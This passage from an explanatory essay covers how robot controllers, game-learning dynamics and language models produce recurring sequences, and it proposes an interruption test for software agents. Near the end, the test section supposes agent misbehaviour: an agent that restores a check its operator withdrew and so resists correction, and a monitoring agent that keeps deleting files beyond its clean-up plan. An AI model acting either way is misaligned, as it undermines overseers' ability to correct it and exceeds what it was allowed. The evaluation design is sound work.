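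The equation for task 2 is the same with the indices exchanged. The first term commits free motivation to the task, faster if the task is urgent. The second term reduces that commitment, faster if the task is not urgent. The third term makes each task suppress the other with strength σ. Reverdy and Koditschek took these equations from a model of honeybees choosing a nest site, in which bees committed to one site physically interfere with those committed to another.

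The model has a deadlock, an equilibrium at which the robot stands halfway between the goals with equal motivation for both. If σ is above 6 and the gain is high enough, the deadlock is unstable and the robot moves back and forth between the goals in a stable limit cycle. For σ = 8 and goals two units apart, the gain must exceed about 10.9 if the urgencies follow the distances instantly. A lag lowers the gain needed for oscillation, because the robot keeps heading for a goal after it has stopped being urgent. In one simulation with a lag of 0.3 time units, a gain of 2.5 was enough.

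The proof for realistic values of the gain and the lag rests on a conjecture that Reverdy and Koditschek checked only numerically. Later tests on real robots support the result. In *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks* (2021), Reverdy, Vasilopoulos and Koditschek had a four-legged robot and a wheeled one patrol between two radio beacons. The cycle appeared indoors, with and without obstacles, and in a park, where the legged robot had to cross grass and an asphalt path. The cycle was less regular in the park, but it persisted over several changes of target even though the researchers had not retuned the controller.

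These tests show that the robot returns to alternating between the two places, but two places are too few to reveal a preferred order, as with Friston and Ao's car. The robots also did not quite reach the places they were visiting. In the indoor test with obstacles, the wheeled robot came no closer than about two metres to a beacon before turning round.

### What happens when a step fails

The equations determine what the patrolling robot does if something blocks its way. Suppose σ = 8, the gain is 10, and a wall stops the robot exactly halfway to goal 1. Both tasks are then equally urgent, but the robot's existing commitment to task 1 suppresses task 2, so the robot pushes against the wall forever. If the wall is instead a tenth of the way from the midpoint to goal 1, task 2 is just urgent enough to take over. The robot turns back, visits goal 2, and returns to the wall. It repeats this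 cycle indefinitely and never reaches goal 1.

In a heteroclinic controller, each stage of the task is a saddle, and each transition between stages is a channel between saddles. *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019) uses such a network as a state machine for a robot. Each saddle lies on its own coordinate axis, and a designer can compute the equations directly from a table of the desired transitions. The controller also calculates how far each transition has progressed, so the robot's movement can follow it continuously instead of jumping from one stage to the next.

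A controller of this kind moves on whether or not the robot has finished, unless a sensor intervenes. With a growth rate of 0.4 per second and noise of size 10⁻⁶, it leaves each stage after about 35 seconds, so it would always cut short a step that takes a minute. A designer can add a signal that pushes the state towards the next saddle when the step is complete. A push of 0.01 early in the stay would make the controller leave about 11 seconds after the push. Without the signal, it still leaves after about 35 seconds, so the noise acts as a timeout. This is useful if a failed step should not hold up the rest, but harmful if the next step depends on the failed one. A controller built on an excitable network, where each state is weakly stable, would wait much longer.

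The third approach uses ordinary attractors. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek programmed a robot with a flat paddle to bat a thrown ball until it came to rest at a chosen spot on the paddle. An obstacle divided the workspace, so the robot had to let go of the ball for part of the way there.

The method chains several controllers, each of which brings the ball to its own goal from anywhere in its basin of attraction. Each controller's goal lies inside the next controller's basin. Among the controllers whose basins contain the ball, the robot always uses the one closest to the end of the chain. If a gust of wind knocks the ball back into an earlier basin, the robot repeats the earlier stages, and if the gust carries the ball forward, the robot skips some. The combined controller guarantees that a ball that starts in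 the safe part of the workspace stays there and reaches the final goal.

Unless something disturbs the ball, the number of stages left can only fall, so the chain cannot run in a loop. It resembles the training of a neural network that passes a series of saddles on its way to a minimum. The chain is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Its target is the ball at rest, and the order of the stages is only a means of reaching it.

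| Controller | A step never finishes | Someone undoes the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation dynamics | Turns back if it got far enough, and otherwise keeps pushing | Goes on to the other goal |
| Heteroclinic channel without sensors | Moves on after its usual stay | Carries on as if the step were still done |
| Chained attractors | Keeps trying | Repeats the step |

Reverdy and colleagues compared their controller in simulation with a conventional robot controller, which switches between separate modes. A very noisy signal indicated which of two goals the robot should visit. The switching controller kept the robot still until it had identified the signal with enough confidence to be right 60% of the time. This took 405.5 time units on average, and the robot then needed about three more to reach the goal. Their controller started moving the robot while it was still undecided, and the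 robot reached the correct goal in 59.7% of 1,000 runs, after 165.6 units on average. The advantage is specific to this task, because moving early has no drawback when both goals lie in roughly the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that one could also design a switching controller that heads for the midpoint while it waits.

### Learners that keep cycling

A sequence can appear without anyone designing it. Two programs that learn by playing against each other can cycle through strategies even though each learns only to improve its own play. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the other learns to play paper, so the first switches to scissors, and so on.

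At the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with a probability of one third. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that a large family of good learners does not settle there. These learners keep a running total of what each move would have earned and favour the moves with the highest totals, while a penalty term keeps them from relying on a single move. In zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) with an equilibrium in which both players use every move, almost every pair of such learners returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again.

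For one common penalty, a short calculation shows why they cannot settle in rock-paper-scissors. The probability of each move then grows at a proportional rate equal to that move's expected payoff minus the player's average payoff, a rule called the replicator dynamic. Let P be the product of all six probabilities, three for each player. The expected payoffs of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero whatever the opponent does, so each player contributes minus three times their own average payoff to the rate of change of ln P. Because the game is zero-sum, these two contributions cancel and P stays constant. P has its largest possible value, 1/729, at the equilibrium. From any other start P is smaller and stays smaller, so the players never approach the equilibrium.

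The players are nevertheless learning well by a standard measure, regret, which is the average extra payoff per unit of time that a player would have received by always using the best single move. For a learner that starts with equal probabilities, the regret after time t is at most (ln 3)/t, or 0.011 after 100 time units. The players' average strategies also approach the equilibrium. Low regret is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour settles.

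This cycling resembles the satellite's orbit more than a limit cycle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the learning rule preserves volume in the space of running totals, as frictionless mechanics does in its state space. A small push moves the learners to a different value of P and nothing brings them back, so no particular cycle is their target, even though they cycle reliably.

In other games, the learners approach a definite cycle. Lloyd Shapley found the first example in 1964, and a similar game shows how it works. Each of two players picks 1, 2 or 3, and 1 counts as following 3. The matcher earns 1 by picking the same number as the runner. The runner earns 1 by picking the number that follows the matcher's. When one of them earns 1 the other earns nothing, and in the remaining cases both lose 1. If both start at 1, the runner does better by moving to 2, then the matcher does better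 by following, and so on. Writing the matcher's number first, they pass through six pairs of choices:

1-1 → 1-2 → 2-2 → 2-3 → 3-3 → 3-1 → 1-1.

Under the replicator dynamic, each pair is a saddle and the six connections form an attracting heteroclinic cycle. A move with zero probability stays at zero, which protects the connections, just as an absent species stays absent in the May-Leonard model. The stays near the saddles also lengthen, and in this game each one eventually lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before.

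Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out which cycles are stable in any game with finitely many players and moves. They draw an arrow from one combination of moves to another whenever a single player would gain by making that switch. A cycle with no arrow leading out of it is always an attractor of the replicator dynamic. Only the directions of the arrows matter, so small changes to the payoffs cannot destroy the cycle. The matcher and the runner are on a cycle of this kind.

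Cycles with arrows leading out need a further test. Biggar and Papadimitriou represent each switch by a matrix and multiply the matrices around the cycle. The largest eigenvalue of the product is the factor by which each lap is longer than the one before. For the matcher and the runner, it is about 270. A cycle is stable if one real eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than all the others and its eigenvector describes a lap in which every stay has a positive length. The test gives the same answer for fictitious play, an older learning rule in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. Cycles of four combinations can persist but are never stable in this sense, because infinitely many orbits lie side by side, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

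### Recurrent sets as the outcome of a game

Results like these have led some researchers to stop treating the equilibrium as the answer to a game. Over the decades, game theorists have proposed dozens of learning rules meant to reach Nash equilibria, but *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that these rules fail to converge in general games. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed that the meaning of a game should be the behaviour that learning leads to. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) explains that they based this on chain recurrence, the loose notion of return in Conley's theorem. The outcomes of the game are then the chain recurrent pieces that the system cannot leave even with arbitrarily small jumps.

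Such outcomes have the advantage of describing what learners do, and they can also be better for the players. If the matcher and the runner both choose at random, which is an equilibrium, each earns zero on average. Near the cycle, one of them is almost always earning 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite an earlier result that in a related three-player game, the payoffs on the cycle can exceed those at the equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor.

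The new kind of outcome predicts more in some games than in others. In rock-paper-scissors, almost every combination of strategies recurs, so the recurrent piece is the entire space of strategies and rules nothing out. For the matcher and the runner, it excludes nearly everything except the loop. Even then, the set does not specify the order of play, for the same reason that the May-Leonard cycle as a set does not specify the order of the species. To say that learners converge to a sequence, one therefore also needs the diagram of arrows, which gives the order.

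### Language models that repeat their own texts

A language model can form a loop by itself if each output becomes the next input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences, and 400 Chinese ones for some of the models. Each text tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, so the model alternated between two groups of similar wordings rather than drifting steadily further from the original.

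Wang and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the share of characters one has to change to turn one text into another. Their score is 1 minus the average distance between texts two rounds apart, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score must be compared with the distance between consecutive texts. With a more elaborate prompt requiring varied grammar, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differs from its source by 0.68, so the texts do alternate, though far from exactly.

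The cycle persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated among four models. It also appeared in other tasks that a model can roughly reverse, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth. When they also showed the model the previous paraphrase and required the new one to differ from both texts, the cycle had three steps instead of two. This suggests that the cycle's length depends on how many recent texts the model has to avoid.

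Wang and colleagues also altered 5% of the text after every round. The score fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, but to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words and to 0.62 when they swapped words. They interpret this as a strong pull back towards the attractor, but the score cannot show whether the model returned to the same two wordings or continued with a slightly different pair after each edit. One could test this by editing the text once, letting the model continue undisturbed, and comparing the result with that from an unedited copy.

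Another of their measurements is better evidence of attraction. At first, reconstructing a text from its paraphrase was much harder for the models than producing the paraphrase. After some rounds, the two tasks were about equally easy. The early rounds thus lose information about the starting text, as we would expect if many texts lead to the same few texts.

The experiment has two limits. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, which favours familiar wordings. The cycle weakened when they chose one of the ten at random instead. Also, all eight models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

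This experiment shows recurring behaviour but not saddles, because the models alternate at every round and never stay in one state for long. To show a saddle in a language-model agent, researchers would have to find a state in which the agent stays for many steps, such as one approach to a problem, and then make small changes at different times during the stay, as in the stimulation test for neural circuits.

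### An interruption test for software agents

For most practical purposes, what an agent does when something interrupts its stages matters more than whether those stages are saddles. The comparison of robot controllers suggests a test. The tester first names the stages of the agent's work, before looking at the results, then runs the agent undisturbed several times to see how often it follows the expected order and achieves the expected result. Next, the tester interferes by displacing the agent within a stage, skipping a stage, undoing a stage, and changing the instruction. After each interference, the tester records whether the agent restores the order, the end result, both or neither.

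Suppose a coding agent is told to fix a bug that makes an online shop show prices in the wrong currency. Its stages are reproducing the bug, changing the code, running the tests and submitting the change. A second agent monitors a server and is told to check the backups, the disk space and the error log, in that order, once an hour.

| Interference | Coding agent | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
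| Displace it within a stage | Delete half of its unfinished edit | Close its connection during the disk check |
| Skip a stage | Insert a correct fix before it changes the code | Mark the disk check as done for this hour |
| Undo a stage | Remove its fix after the tests have passed | Delete the record of the backup check |
| Change the instruction | Name a different bug | Reverse the order of the checks |

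If the coding agent has a plan with an end, it should restore the result by the shortest route. If someone else inserts the fix, it should run the tests, submit the change and stop. If someone removes its fix, it should put the fix back and run the tests again. Its actions will come in a different order than in an undisturbed run, but the shop will show the right prices. In this respect, the agent works like the robot with the paddle.

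A standing routine has no final result to restore. When someone marks the disk check as done, the monitoring agent should go on to the error log and include all three checks again in the next hour. After the lost connection, it should reconnect and finish the disk check. If someone deletes the record of the backup check, repeating it at once and waiting for the next round are both compatible with a routine. The agent must return to the same order and keep checking even after finding everything in good condition.

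Suppose the coding agent gets stuck. One test passes only if a time limit is 5 seconds, another only if it is 30, and the agent keeps switching between the two values. The first type of interference will not reveal the problem. If someone sets the limit to 17 seconds, the agent changes it to 5 or 30 and continues as before, which looks like a robust routine. It is more revealing to skip a stage by inserting a fix that passes both tests at any time limit. If the agent then submits the change and stops, it had a plan and lacked only a way to carry it out. If it keeps changing the time limit, the loop no longer depends on the result it was supposed to achieve.

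The stuck agent and the monitoring agent both return to their order of steps after small disturbances, but we can tell them apart by changing the instruction. If the new instruction reverses the order, the monitoring agent should adopt the reversed order and return to it after further disturbances. This is retargetability in Flint's sense, because a small change, here one sentence, gives the agent a new target. The stuck agent would continue with the old edits even after someone had named a different bug.

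| | Plan with an end | Standing routine | Loop the agent is stuck in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small displacement | Restores the result | Restores the order | Restores the order |
| Someone else supplies the result | Stops | Does not apply, or continues next round | Continues |
| New instruction | Pursues the new result | Follows the new order | Repeats the old steps |

The test can mislead if the task forces the order. The coding agent cannot test a fix before writing it, so even an agent with no preference about order would edit before testing. The monitoring agent's three checks could come in any order, so the order it follows is better evidence of a preference.

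A language-model agent usually has a record of its earlier steps, and perhaps a written checklist. If it follows the order only because it rereads the checklist, deleting a line will remove a stage for good. The routine can still count as a target, because a reward machine also uses a small memory to keep its place in a sequence. But where the order is stored determines what an accident or an attacker would have to change, and one can find out by altering the checklist and the record separately.

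Whether an agent should restore a missing stage depends on why it is missing. The agent should put the disk check back if a software error removed it from the list, but leave it out if the operator withdrew it. The list may look the same in both cases, so the agent has to rely on where the change came from. An agent that always restores the check is robust but hard to correct, while one that always accepts the removal is easy to correct but also easy to sabotage.

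A single agent can also switch from one kind of sequence to another. Suppose the monitoring agent finds the disk almost full and its instructions allow it to delete old temporary files. It then has a finite plan to carry out within its standing routine. We can test the plan by interfering during the clean-up. To test the routine, we can wait until the disk has enough space and check whether the agent goes on to the error log, as it should. If it keeps looking for more files to delete, the plan has replaced the routine.
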